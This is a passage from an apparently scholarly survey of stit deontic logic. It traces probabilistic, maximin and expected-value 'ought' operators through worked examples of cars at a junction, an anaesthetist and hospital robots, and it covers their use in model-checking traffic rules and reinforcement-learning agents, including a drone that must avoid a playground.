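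For a car to use such knowledge, the logic would have to drop the condition and also let the car ignore states that it knows are not actual, much as Horty's conditional obligations ignore histories on which their antecedents are false. Suppose that only the condition is dropped, and that the westbound car knows the northbound car is going. The subjective ranking still compares braking with going in both states, including the one in which the northbound car brakes. Neither act is better, so the westbound car has no subjective obligation to brake.

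## From dominance to expected value, 2011 to 2021

Under the objective and subjective oughts, an unlikely state counts as much as a likely one. A driver who is almost sure that the other car will stop therefore has the same obligations as one who is almost sure that it won't. Logicians needed probabilities to distinguish the two drivers.

### Acting on an estimate of success

Broersen's *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (2011) gives the example of someone who tries to open a door. She knows what she is choosing to do and thinks it unlikely that anyone is holding the door shut from the other side, but someone is, and she fails. Ordinary stit implies only that she did not see to it that the door opened, which would also be true if she had walked past it.

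Broersen's model gives each agent a probability for every choice open to every other agent at the same moment. These probabilities are degrees of belief, so they can be badly wrong. They add up to 1 for each other agent, and no choice that is really open gets probability zero. Because simultaneous choices are independent, Broersen multiplies the probabilities for separate agents to get the probability of a combination of their choices. An act's chance of success with respect to A is the total probability of the combinations that lead to A when the agent performs that act.

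A new operator then expresses that an agent makes a choice that it believes has at least chance *c* of bringing about A in the next state. If *c* is 1, this is equivalent to strictly seeing to it that A, and if *c* is 0, it is trivially true. The operator handles the skidding car better than strict stit does. Suppose, as Broersen allows, that nature counts as a further agent, and that the westbound driver believes nature makes a braking car skid one time in a million. Braking then no longer guarantees that there will be no crash, but the driver believes it has at least a 0.999999 chance of avoiding one.

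Broersen uses the same probabilities to define an attempt. An agent attempts A if no other act has a higher chance of bringing about A and at least one has a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket can therefore be an attempt to win the jackpot, even if the chance of winning is tiny. Because at least one other act must have a lower chance, one choice is never an attempt at both A and not-A. The two chances add up to 1, so an act with the highest chance of A has the lowest chance of not-A.

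At the junction, let *p* be the westbound car's probability that the northbound car goes. If the westbound car brakes, the chance that exactly one car brakes is *p*, and if it goes, the chance is 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.2, going gives the higher chance, so it is an attempt to see to it that exactly one car brakes, but it also carries a 20 per cent chance of a crash. Whether a choice is an attempt depends on how likely success is but not on how bad failure would be, so attempts cannot determine what an agent ought to do. Broersen's journal article *Probabilistic stit logic and its decomposition* (2013) separates the operator into a part about choice and a part about graded belief, and does not cover obligation.

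### Chance events as states

In 2014 Bartha, the reviewer who had objected to Horty's shared values, proposed several ways to strengthen the dominance ought. His first step, which needs no probabilities, was to add chance events such as coin tosses and dice rolls to the states. Horty had counted only the other agents' simultaneous choices as states.

A chance event qualifies if it happens at the moment of choice and, like other agents' choices, satisfies both weak and strong independence. This means that each possible result is compatible with every act, and that the actual result would have been the same whichever act the agent chose.

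Some obligations depend on this step. Suppose that a coin toss determines what each guest at a party receives, and that guests who gamble do better on either result. The values here are invented:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Guest gambles | 10 | 4 |
| Guest declines | 5 | 3 |

As with the examiner drawn by lot, Horty's definition puts heads and tails in the same state. Declining when the coin lands heads (5) is better than gambling when it lands tails (4), so neither act dominates. Bartha's definition treats heads and tails as separate states, so gambling dominates declining and the guest ought to gamble.

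The same step can preserve obligations that an unlikely accident would otherwise cancel. If a student is equally exposed to a sudden illness whether she studies or slacks, the illness counts as a separate state. Studying can then still dominate slacking, provided it is no worse than slacking when she falls ill.

The step fails for chance events that the agent's own act sets off. If the coin is tossed only when the guest gambles, there is no history on which she declines and the coin lands heads, so the toss cannot define a state. Skidding is another example, because a car skids only if it brakes. Bartha represents such events by the probability of each outcome given the act and the state.

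Later events are also excluded. Joyce counts everything outside the agent's control as part of the state, including future events. Bartha thinks this is harmless only if the present choice does not affect whether those events occur.

### Two stronger oughts

Even with chance events included, dominance often gives no verdict. Bartha therefore defined obligations based on two rules from decision theory. The first, maximin, needs only a ranking of outcomes. For finitely many acts, his version is:

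1. *Maximin ranking:* act K′ is better than act K if K′ strongly dominates K. If neither act weakly dominates the other, K′ is better if its worst history has a higher value than the worst history in K.
2. *Maximin ought:* the agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every act that no other act beats in this ranking.

In the original gamble, a gambler with $5 ought to keep it rather than stake it, because staking it could leave her with nothing. Bartha applies dominance before maximin because of a children's version, in which gambling yields 10 on heads and 5 on tails, while declining always yields 5. Plain maximin is indifferent between the two choices because their worst results are equal, although a child who gambles might gain and cannot lose.

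The other rule uses expected value. Bartha applies it to a single agent who faces chance mechanisms with known probabilities. An outcome such as "she wins" can cover histories with different values, because later events may also matter. Those events may have no known probabilities, so he compares the ranges within which the expected values must lie. Suppose that winning a fair toss is worth at least 9, losing is worth at least 2, and declining is worth 5. The expected value of gambling is at least 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5, so the agent ought to gamble. The maximin ought requires the agent to decline, because losing may be worth as little as 2.

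In this ranking, one act is better than another if its expected value is at least as high for every choice of histories to represent the outcomes, and higher for at least one choice. Bartha's printed formula omits the probabilities of the states. This does not affect his examples, which use a fair coin, but the formula would need the probabilities if the coin were loaded.

Suppose, in the miners' puzzle, that a draw by lot sends the miners into one of the shafts at the moment the rescuers place their sandbags. Dominance gives no verdict, but maximin and expected value do. Under maximin, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, because this saves nine miners for certain, while blocking a shaft may save none. Expected value gives the same advice if the shafts are equally likely, but it favours blocking a shaft if the chance that the miners are in it exceeds 0.9. Maximin forbids this even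 if the chance is 0.999.

### Which rules preserve the dominance obligations

Bartha regards Horty's theory as a weak decision theory that stronger rules should extend without cancelling any of its obligations. With finitely many acts, a rule keeps all of those obligations if it always ranks a strongly dominated act strictly below the act that dominates it, because it then permits only optimal acts.

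Bartha's general condition is slightly too weak. It requires only that a rule never rank an act below another act that the first weakly dominates. Plain maximin satisfies this but does not produce the obligation in the children's gamble. The stricter condition requires the rule to rank the dominating act higher. Bartha's combined maximin ranking meets it by definition, and expected value meets it if every state, and every outcome that can occur in that state, has a positive probability.

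Bartha also holds that the maximin ought preserves every dominance obligation when there are infinitely many acts, using a general clause modelled on Horty's. That is not quite right. Suppose there are two states, and that for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards the agent has a plain act and a deluxe act:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain act *n* | 1 − 1/*n* | 1 − 1/*n* |
| Deluxe act *n* | 1 − 1/*n* | 2 |

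Each deluxe act strongly dominates the plain act with the same number, and only deluxe acts weakly dominate a deluxe act. Under Horty's clause, the agent therefore ought to choose a deluxe act. But plain act *n* + 1 has a better worst case than deluxe act *n*, and neither dominates the other. Every deluxe act therefore has a plain act above it in the maximin ranking, and the obligation to choose a deluxe act disappears. This flaw matters little for machines with a fixed list of options, but it shows that putting dominance first is not always enough.

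### Both cars reason alike

At the junction, the worst result of braking is worth 6 and the worst result of going is worth −100, so under the maximin ought each car ought to brake. If both brake, they avoid a crash but miss the two outcomes worth 10. But a car that knew the other would follow maximin could safely go.

The expectation-based ought makes each car's obligation depend on *p*, its probability that the other car goes. This extends Bartha's rule, which he did not define for several agents. The expected values are:

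- *Braking:* 6(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 6 + 4*p*
- *Going:* 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

They are equal when *p* is 4/114, or about 0.035, so a car ought to brake if it thinks the other is more likely than that to go. The severity of a crash now matters, which it didn't under dominance. If a crash is worth −1,000,000, a car ought to brake whenever *p* exceeds about 4 in a million.

A car's estimate may be reasonable on its evidence and still be wrong about a car that reasons in the same way:

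| Westbound car's *p* | Northbound car's *p* | What the cars ought to do | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | both go | −100 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | both brake | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | westbound brakes, northbound goes | 10 |

In the first row, each car treats the other as almost certain to brake, so both go. In the second, each gives the other a high enough chance of going that both brake. Any estimate the cars share leads them to act alike, unless it falls exactly on the threshold. If each car then works out what the other will do, it has reason to switch, but if both switch, they again act alike. The cars do well in the last row because their estimates differ in a way that makes one go and the other brake. That difference has to come from something outside the rule, such as a traffic law or an agreed plan.

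### What the anaesthetist ought to do

The uncertainty at the junction is about a choice that another agent is making now, while the anaesthetist in the case based on *The Verdict* doesn't know whether the patient ate earlier. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen defined a single ought that covers both kinds of uncertainty, which they call the doxastic ought, from the Greek word for belief.

Their starting point is the agent's information set, which contains every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Since agents know which acts they are performing, all the situations in the set involve the same act or its counterparts at other moments. For finite models, the definitions are:

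1. *Expected value of an act:* take every history in every counterpart of the act. Multiply its value by the probability that the agent gives it, conditional on the information set the agent has when performing the act. Then add the results.
2. *Belief-based ought:* the agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every counterpart of every act with the highest expected value.

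In the example, the patient first eats or refuses to eat. The anaesthetist then gives or withholds the drug, without knowing what the patient did:

| | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist gives the drug | 1 | −1 |
| Anaesthetist withholds it | 0 | 0 |

The model has eight situations, because it includes the earlier moment when the patient chooses. The four on histories where the patient does not eat have probability 0.9/4 each, and the four where the patient eats have probability 0.1/4 each. Two situations are compatible with what the anaesthetist knows when she gives the drug, one with an empty stomach and one with a full one. Given this information, the probability of an empty stomach is 0.9/4 divided by 1/4, or 0.9. The expected value of giving the drug is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and that of withholding it is 0. She ought to give it, and she knows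 that she ought to.

In fact the patient has eaten, so objectively she ought to withhold the drug. She has no subjective obligation either way, because giving it is better if the stomach is empty and worse if it is full. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think the belief-based obligation and her ignorance that the patient had eaten help to excuse her. Broersen's *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* uses the term "moral misfortune" for such cases, in which an agent makes the good choice and the outcome is bad.

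The excuse depends heavily on the values. With these numbers, a death is as bad as a successful preparation for surgery is good, so she ought to give the drug whenever the chance of an empty stomach is above one half. Few hospitals would accept that. If death is worth −100, giving the drug at a probability of 0.9 has an expected value of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and she ought to withhold it unless she is more than 99 per cent sure that the stomach is empty. An anaesthetist who trusts a properly kept chart might well be that sure, but a probability of 0.9 would no longer excuse her.

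The logic can also describe what she would have believed if she had learned more. For example, if she had learned that the patient had eaten, she would have been certain that the drug would kill. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, so that an agent can revise its beliefs after learning something to which it had given probability zero. The usual definition would divide by zero in that case. They left open how to axiomatize obligations that change as the agent learns more.

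Belief-based obligations obey laws similar to those of the subjective ought. An agent that has such an obligation knows that it has it, and can perform an act that would knowingly fulfil it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give a complete set of axioms and a procedure for deciding which formulas are valid, but only for a wider class of models. In these models, a history can have three unrelated values, one for each kind of ought.

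### When an act is evidence about the state

None of the three oughts implies another. The anaesthetist's case shows this for most pairs, since her objective obligation is to withhold the drug, her belief-based obligation is to give it, and she has no subjective obligation at all. It does not show whether a subjective obligation implies a belief-based one. For this, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen change the numbers and reach a stronger conclusion, that the two obligations can contradict each other:

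| | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the drug | value 2, probability 0.05 | value 0, probability 0.45 |
| Withholds it | value 1, probability 0.45 | value 0, probability 0.05 |

Giving the drug is now better if the stomach is empty and no worse if it is full, so she subjectively ought to give it. Given that she gives the drug, the chance of an empty stomach is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the expected value of giving it is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Given that she withholds it, the chance is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so the expected value of withholding it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She therefore has a belief-based obligation to withhold the drug, and the contradiction does arise under their definitions.

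However, it arises only because her probability that the patient has eaten changes with her own act, even though nothing she does now can affect whether the patient has eaten. Before taking her own act into account, she assigns an empty stomach probability 0.5. If we use that figure for both acts, giving the drug is worth 1 on average and withholding it 0.5, so she ought to give it under either definition.

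More generally, the two oughts never contradict each other if there are finitely many acts and the probabilities of the possible moments and states do not depend on the agent's act. The reason is much the same as for the objective and subjective oughts, which also never contradict each other. If an act with the highest expected value is not subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal act is at least as good at every moment and in every state, so that act also has the highest expected value.

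The conflict is thus a form of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's act is evidence about something it cannot affect. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, the formula gives $900,000 for taking the closed box alone and $101,000 for taking both, while the subjective ranking ranks taking both higher. Ramírez Abarca also compares conflicts between the belief-based and objective oughts to Newcomb's problem, but in those conflicts the act need not be evidence about the facts. In the original anaesthetist example, the anaesthetist's probability for an empty stomach is 0.9 whichever act she performs, and the conflict arises because she doesn't know the facts.

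The same formula lets a car's own choice affect its estimate of what another car is choosing now. Suppose the westbound car believes that the two cars run similar software and gives these probabilities to the four outcomes:

| | Northbound car brakes | Northbound car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound car brakes | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Westbound car goes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Overall, the chance that the northbound car goes is 0.02. Bartha follows causal decision theory, which holds this figure fixed because the westbound car's choice does not influence the northbound car's. Braking then has an expected value of 6.08 and going has 7.8, so the westbound car ought to go. Under Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's formula, the chance that the northbound car goes is about 0.01 if the westbound car brakes and 0.5 if it goes. The expected value is then about 6.04 for braking and −45 for going, so the westbound car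 ought to brake.

If both cars have these beliefs and reason causally, they crash. This seems to favour the conditional formula, but a causal decision theorist can reply that the beliefs are at fault, because a car that knew how the other reasoned would not give it a 98 per cent chance of braking. The more basic objection is that the conditional formula does not fit the rest of the theory. Strong independence implies that the northbound car would have made the same choice whatever the westbound car did, so treating the westbound car's act as a way to improve the odds abandons the assumption behind dominance.

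Broersen had avoided the issue in 2011, because his probabilities for another agent's choices do not depend on what the believer chooses. But he multiplied these probabilities, which assumes that the other agents act independently of one another. If ten approaching cars each have a 1 per cent chance of going, the chance that at least one goes is about 9.6 per cent if they act independently, but only 1 per cent if they run the same program and always act alike. A designer could keep the causal approach and still allow for such links among the other cars.

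### Where the probabilities come from

In his 2001 book, Horty considered an ought based on expected value and decided against it. According to Ramírez Abarca, Horty rejected it because the necessary probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless. Horty meant the probability that each history would occur if the agent performed the act. This probability is hard to determine when the history depends on someone else's free choice, because the tree shows which choices are possible but not how likely they are.

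Ramírez Abarca replies that the probabilities can represent the agent's beliefs. This answers the charge that they are meaningless, since people do have more or less confidence in what others will do. But the logic places no conditions on how an agent forms that confidence. A reckless driver who is convinced that everyone else will brake has a belief-based obligation to go. The belief-based ought therefore can't excuse anyone without a separate account of which beliefs are justified. In the anaesthetist example, the chart justifies the belief, but the logic doesn't represent that justification.

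Bartha is more cautious and assigns probabilities to the outcomes of coins, dice and other well-understood mechanisms, but to another agent's choice only if that agent uses such a mechanism to decide. Game theorists call choosing this way a mixed strategy. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. No act is dominant, and a player who reliably shows heads will lose to an opponent who notices. A player who shows heads with probability one half breaks even on average whatever the opponent does.

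To derive an obligation from this, Bartha treats each mixed strategy as a further act, available at the same moment as the ordinary ones. If the player instead consulted a randomizing device earlier, she would still face the original choice afterwards, and it would be unclear why she should follow its result. He then ranks the strategies by their lowest expected value across the opponent's possible choices. In Matching Pennies, each player ought to show heads with probability one half, which is also the game's only equilibrium. The player needs no estimate of the opponent's choice, so the objection about free choices does not arise.

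Bartha's definition covers only games between two players in which one's gain is the other's loss. A theorem guarantees that such games have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and all their equilibria have the same expected value. The junction has three equilibria, which differ in value. In two of them exactly one car goes, and the value is 10. In the third, each car goes with probability 4/114, the expected value is only about 6.14, and the cars crash about once in 800 encounters.

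Applying Bartha's ranking to the junction anyway would require this third pattern of behaviour. Going with probability 4/114 yields an expected value of about 6.14 whatever the other car does, slightly more than the 6 that braking guarantees. Few people would want cars to take this gamble for such a small gain, which suggests that −100 is far too mild a value for a crash. If each car instead uses 4/114 as its estimate of the probability that the other will go, the two estimates are consistent with an equilibrium, but braking and going have equal expected values, so the expectation-based ought requires neither.

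Bartha notes that decision theorists often take probabilities from observed frequencies. An engineer could record how often human drivers fail to stop at similar junctions. That frequency might change once drivers learned how automated cars behave. If those cars always braked, other drivers would have reason to go. This would be an improvement if everyone shared the same values, since exactly one car would brake, but drivers who cared only about their own time could exploit the automated cars' braking.

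A car can have an obligation even when the exact probabilities are unknown. If the evidence shows only that the chance of the other car going is between 0.1 and 0.9, braking is worth at least 6.4 and going at most −1, so the car ought to brake. This extends Bartha's comparison of ranges from uncertain values to uncertain probabilities. When the range includes the threshold of 0.035, the comparison does not determine what the car ought to do, and the choice depends on how much risk the designer will accept.

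## Computing obligations for robots and learning agents, 2005 to 2025

A person can work out the obligations at a junction with four histories by hand, but a robot's choices may open up millions of histories. Researchers have used two kinds of program to compute the obligations, applying a theorem prover to Horty's logic in 2005 and a model checker in 2020. A theorem prover derives conclusions from premises that people write down. A model checker determines whether a given statement is true in a mathematical model of the machine.

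### Two robots in a hospital

Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, supplied the axioms that a theorem prover needs for a simplified version of Horty's logic. Its models leave out time and contain only a set of possible worlds, a value for each world, and, for each agent, a division of the worlds into choice cells. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, reports that every consistent formula is true in some finite model whose only values are 0 and 1, and that a program can always decide whether a formula follows from the axioms. The axioms also stay the same if each agent has its own values, so they do not depend on the shared values that Bartha criticised.

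In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello built the simplified logic into a theorem prover. They explained in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006) that they wanted robots to perform only actions that are provably permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. They trusted proof more than testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case. They also chose a style of proof that resembles ordinary argument, so that human overseers could follow it.

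Their example has two hospital robots. The first looks after a patient on life support who should gradually recover. The second looks after a patient who is in fair condition but extreme pain and needs an expensive drug. Murakami gives the ranking of the outcomes:

| | Second robot gives the drug | Second robot withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| First robot continues life support | best | bad |
| First robot ends life support | very bad | worst |

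The prover checked which of four ethical codes guarantees the best outcome. Under a harsh utilitarian code, the first robot ends life support. Under a common-sense code, the second robot does not delay the drug. The other two codes are versions of these that govern both robots. The prover found that only the common-sense code for both robots implies the best outcome. When that code governs the second robot alone, the first remains free to end life support. The proof also assumes compliance, in the sense that if a robot is ever obligated to see to it that it is obligated to do something, the robot does that thing.

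The obligations were premises here because Bringsjord and colleagues encoded the logic's rules of inference but not its models. Horty's definition would have derived suitable obligations from the ranking alone. The hospital is an easy case because the outcome is better if the first robot continues life support, whatever the second does, and better if the second gives the drug, whatever the first does. At the junction neither act dominates, so a prover could conclude that a car ought to brake only if someone had already added a rule requiring it.

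Murakami also concluded that the simplified logic differs little from standard deontic logic, an older system in which a duty is whatever holds in all morally ideal worlds. It therefore has the same paradoxes. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) discusses one that would matter to a robot that has already broken a rule. In this paradox, holiday cottages must have no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Suppose having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and any other fence 7. Horty's full logic gives the right result while the owner can still choose, because it has conditional obligations, which the simplified logic lacks. But even the full logic fails once it is settled that there will be a fence. It treats whatever is settled as obligatory, so it implies that the owner ought to see to it that there is a fence, which contradicts the original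 rule.

The same survey says that no procedure can decide stit formulas with two or more agents. This overstates the result it cites, by Herzig and Schwarzentruber, which concerns groups and requires at least three agents.

### Traffic rules as obligations

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of six rules from Mobileye, a division of Intel, which are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* translated four of them into Horty's logic, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, revised the translation:

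| Rule | Translation in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit a car from behind | A car ought to see to it that it does not collide with the car ahead |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | A car ought to see to it that it never cuts in recklessly |
| 3. Right of way is given, not taken | Each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without right of way, and the cars together ought to see to it that one of them has it |
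| 6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | A car that wants to change lanes may refrain from waiting until others give way |

The formalization omits the fourth rule, which asks for care where visibility is poor, and the fifth, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, because both seemed too vague.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also consider a weaker version of the first rule, under which a car ought to refrain from deliberatively seeing to a collision. A car can satisfy this version even when nothing it does now can rule out a later collision. At the junction, however, it requires nothing, because neither car alone can guarantee a crash.

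The third rule was harder to formalize. In the first version, a car takes the right of way if it proceeds when some other car has not given way, so each car ought to see to it that either it does not proceed or all the others give way. A car sliding on a wet road cannot help proceeding, so it ought to see to it that all the others give way. To avoid this absurd duty, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the rule to "if the car does not have right of way, it does not proceed". But this is logically equivalent to "the car has right of way or it does not proceed", so the sliding car now ought to see to it that it has right of way. The rule needs an explicit exception for cars that cannot stop.

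The sixth rule is an obligation in the 2020 paper, which stresses that a car must sometimes force its way in. In the 2021 paper it is only a permission, so a car may wait if it prefers. Permission in this logic is weak, since a car may see to it that A whenever it has no obligation to see to it that not-A. Under the dominance ought, each car at the junction has no obligation to avoid a crash, so it has permission to crash.

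Both papers also criticise the principle that a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. A car that brakes repeatedly may lead the driver behind it to do the same, until a third car hits the second. On the papers' reading, the rules allow a car to refrain from refraining from seeing to such an accident. In deliberative stit, refraining from refraining from seeing to something is equivalent to seeing to it, so the rules allow a car to see to accidents between other cars.

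The rules do have this gap, but the proof does not fit the example. The third driver could have kept a safe distance, so the first car did not guarantee the accident. Under deliberative stit, it therefore did not see to it that the accident happened. To cover such cases, the logic would need an account of causal contribution like the one Baltag, Canavotto and Smets developed.

### Checking a highway controller

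Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to find out which obligations an existing design has. They model a car as an automaton with a finite number of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a number for each transition. The automaton's possible runs form a stit tree, and a rule combines the numbers along each history to give that history's value.

For every act available at the start, the model checker finds the best and the worst value that can follow. It discards an act if its best value is lower than the worst value of some other act. It treats the remaining acts as optimal and checks whether A is true on every history that begins with one of them.

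This procedure misses some of Horty's obligations. In the version of the junction where braking takes no time, each car ought to brake, but the checker does not discard going because the best value of going, 10, only equals the worst value of braking. More seriously, the checker compares whole choice cells instead of acts state by state. It would therefore find no obligation to study for the student who may face a tough or a lenient examiner, because the ranges of values for studying and slacking overlap.

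Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the checker on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. The controller prevents collisions if every car uses it. The checker confirmed that a car with this controller can enter the highway, can reach the exit within four steps and has at least one future without a collision. But it found that the car has no obligation to avoid collisions, because a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did. The only exception is when the car has already given up trying to enter. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a group.

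They found no such obligation even on the condition that a collision never happens. This odd result comes from their definition, which uses the condition to select the best acts but then requires those acts to guarantee safety without assuming it.

In a second model, they built another driver's behaviour into the car's own automaton, so that a collision happens only if the car does not yield and the other driver is aggressive. If yielding has a high enough weight, the car ought to avoid a collision at the next step. With other weights, not yielding is also optimal, so the obligation disappears. With weights that favour cautious cruising, an ambulance loses its permission to leave the highway early. A designer can use the checker to find such side effects before anyone builds the car.

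### Reading obligations off expected rewards

In 2022 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced dominance with expected value in a logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. Bartha and others had already argued over whether to use expected value at all. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) applies the logic to programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

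The standard model for such a program is a Markov decision process (MDP). It specifies the positions the agent can be in, the acts available at each, the probability that an act leads from one position to another, and the rewards. An MDP can be unrolled into a stit model. The starting position becomes the first moment, and each later visit to a position becomes a new moment. Each act becomes a choice cell. Each possible run becomes a history, whose value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

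For one agent, the definitions are:

1. *Score of an act:* for each moment the act may lead to, take the score of the best act available there, and average these scores using the probabilities of reaching the moments. At the end of the tree, the score is the expected value of the act's histories.
2. *Expectation-based ought:* the agent ought to see to it that A if every act with the highest score guarantees A.

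The usual methods for solving an MDP choose exactly the acts with the highest scores, so a designer can use existing software to find these acts.

The 2024 paper illustrates the definitions with a small tree. At the first moment, the agent chooses between K1 and K2. K1 leads with certainty to a second moment, where the agent chooses between K3 and K4:

| Acts | Expected value |
|---|---|
| K1, then K3 | 7.0 |
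| K1, then K4 | 6.8 |
| K2 | 7.5 |

K1 scores 7.0, because K3 is the better of the two acts that can follow it. K2 scores 7.5, so it is the only optimal act, and the agent ought to see to whatever K2 guarantees. The sentence B is true on both histories in K2, so the agent ought to see to it that B. The sentence H is true on only one, so K2 does not guarantee H. But that history has a probability of at least 0.5, so K2 guarantees that H has at least an even chance.

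Putting the probability inside the obligation solves the problem of the skidding car. Even if a braking car skids once in a million times, braking guarantees that the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, so the car can be obligated to see to that.

### Obligations of a whole strategy

K1 is scored as if the agent will choose well later, but the agent is obligated to see to it that A only if A is true on every history that the best first act leaves open. Suppose the history that follows K1 and K3 is worth 10 instead of 7, and that A is true only on that history. K1 now scores 10 and is the best first act. But the agent could still choose K4 after K1, and A would then be false. The agent therefore has no obligation to see to it that A, although it will do so if it makes the best choice each time.

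Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a second kind of obligation for this purpose, adapted from Horty. A strategy (called a "policy" in reinforcement learning) specifies what the agent will do at each moment. A strategy is optimal if it selects only optimal acts. The agent strategically ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history compatible with an optimal strategy. In the altered example, the optimal strategy is K1 followed by K3, so the agent strategically ought to see to it that A.

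This suits a machine that will keep to its strategy. It would be bad advice for an agent that is likely to choose K4 at the second moment, because that agent would get 6.8 on average, whereas K2 would have given it 7.5. Agents that keep learning, or that someone may retrain halfway through a task, can be in that position.

The corresponding checker first finds an optimal strategy, then deletes every transition the strategy does not use and checks whether A is true in what remains. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried it on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 positions, 15 acts at each position and more than 3 million transitions. On an old laptop processor, the obligation checks they list took 21 to 25 seconds. Checking whether the agent had any strategy that could secure the same results took 47 to 63 seconds. Obligations are quicker to check because fewer than 200,000 transitions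 remain once the strategy is fixed.

If several strategies are optimal, the checker picks one using a tie-breaking rule. It may therefore report an obligation that does not exist, because the definition requires A to be true under every optimal strategy.

### The drone and the playground

In the main experiment of the 2024 paper, a drone carries biohazardous material across a small grid to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The hospital gives a reward of 10, and every other square gives a penalty of 1. The fastest route crosses a playground, which the designers want the drone to avoid with a probability of at least 0.75.

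The strategy with the highest expected reward, 142, has almost no chance of avoiding the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore adjusted it in small steps. They calculated which changes would raise the probability of avoiding the playground and which would raise the expected reward. Averaging the two sets of changes raised the probability almost to 1 but lowered the expected reward below 110. They got a better result by raising the probability whenever it was below 0.75 and the reward otherwise. The probability then stayed around 0.75, and the expected reward was almost 120. Meeting the obligation thus reduced the expected reward by about 15 per cent.

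They also considered letting the drone cross the playground if it first visited a checkpoint for a safety inspection. A strategy in an MDP depends only on the drone's current position, so the drone cannot remember that it has passed the inspection and change its route afterwards. As a result, a strategy that reliably visited the checkpoint earned less than 40.

A harder test used 24 random grids in which the agent did not know the rewards in advance. The agent had to keep its probability of avoiding squares with coins above 0.75, although coins carried a reward. During training, a filter called a shield blocked any act that would break the rule. The average probability that the agent would comply without the shield rose but levelled off below 0.75. When the agent relied on the shield and pursued only reward, this probability fell below 0.2, because the shield had always kept it away from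 the coins and it had not learned to avoid them itself.

These experiments use the logic in a way that does not match its definition of obligation, under which the drone's obligations are whatever its reward-maximizing strategy guarantees. That strategy almost always crosses the playground, so the drone strategically ought to see to it that it probably crosses the playground. The duty to avoid the playground comes from the designers. Changing the strategy makes the drone do what they want, but gives it no new obligation because the rewards stay the same.

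Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this mismatch by distinguishing the explicit reward, which represents the agent's mission, from an implicit reward, which nobody writes down and from which the obligation comes. They admit that this may be circular. Some rules may be impossible to express as rewards for single steps, and one would then need the rule itself to decide which histories deserve a high value, so the value would no longer explain the obligation. Van Berkel and Lyon's models mark ideal histories without numbers, which seems a more direct way to represent a rule that designers impose.

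### Learning under an obligation

Makarova and Abbas also give an algorithm for finding a good strategy that obeys such a rule. It starts with a strategy that obeys the rule and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it compares only the acts that keep the probability of success high enough, and it switches to the best one if that increases the expected reward. It stops when no single switch helps.

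According to their main theorem, the result is a local optimum, so no change at a single position would improve the strategy without breaking the rule. In a model with six positions, where the agent had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3, the algorithm stopped at a strategy worth 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one worth 78.71. The two strategies differ in what the agent does at two positions, and neither change alone increased the reward from the start. Regan's two-button example has the same structure, except that the two choices are made by two agents instead of by one agent at two positions.

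Occasional random switches can help the algorithm escape a local optimum. In the same model, but under a rule that required the agent to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard with a probability of at least 0.85, the algorithm found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting. With random switching, it would eventually try the best strategy in any model, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little better than trying every strategy in turn.

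The algorithm, as printed, also does not guarantee the theorem's claim that every intermediate strategy obeys the rule. The rule concerns the probability of success from the start, but the algorithm tests the probability from the position where it is considering a switch. Suppose the agent moves from the start to a second position half the time and fails otherwise. Suppose also that the rule requires a probability of success of at least 0.4. If the agent always succeeds from the second position, its overall chance is 0.5. The algorithm would allow a more rewarding act there that succeeds only half the time, because 0.5 is above 0.4. The overall chance would then be 0.25, which breaks the rule. Recalculating the probability from the start before each switch would prevent this.

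### Other agents as chance

A Markov decision process (MDP) has only one agent, so Makarova and Abbas treat all other agents as part of the model's uncertainty, along with wind and slippery roads. This makes the calculations manageable, but it removes the distinction stit logic was designed to draw between what one agent guarantees and what others determine.

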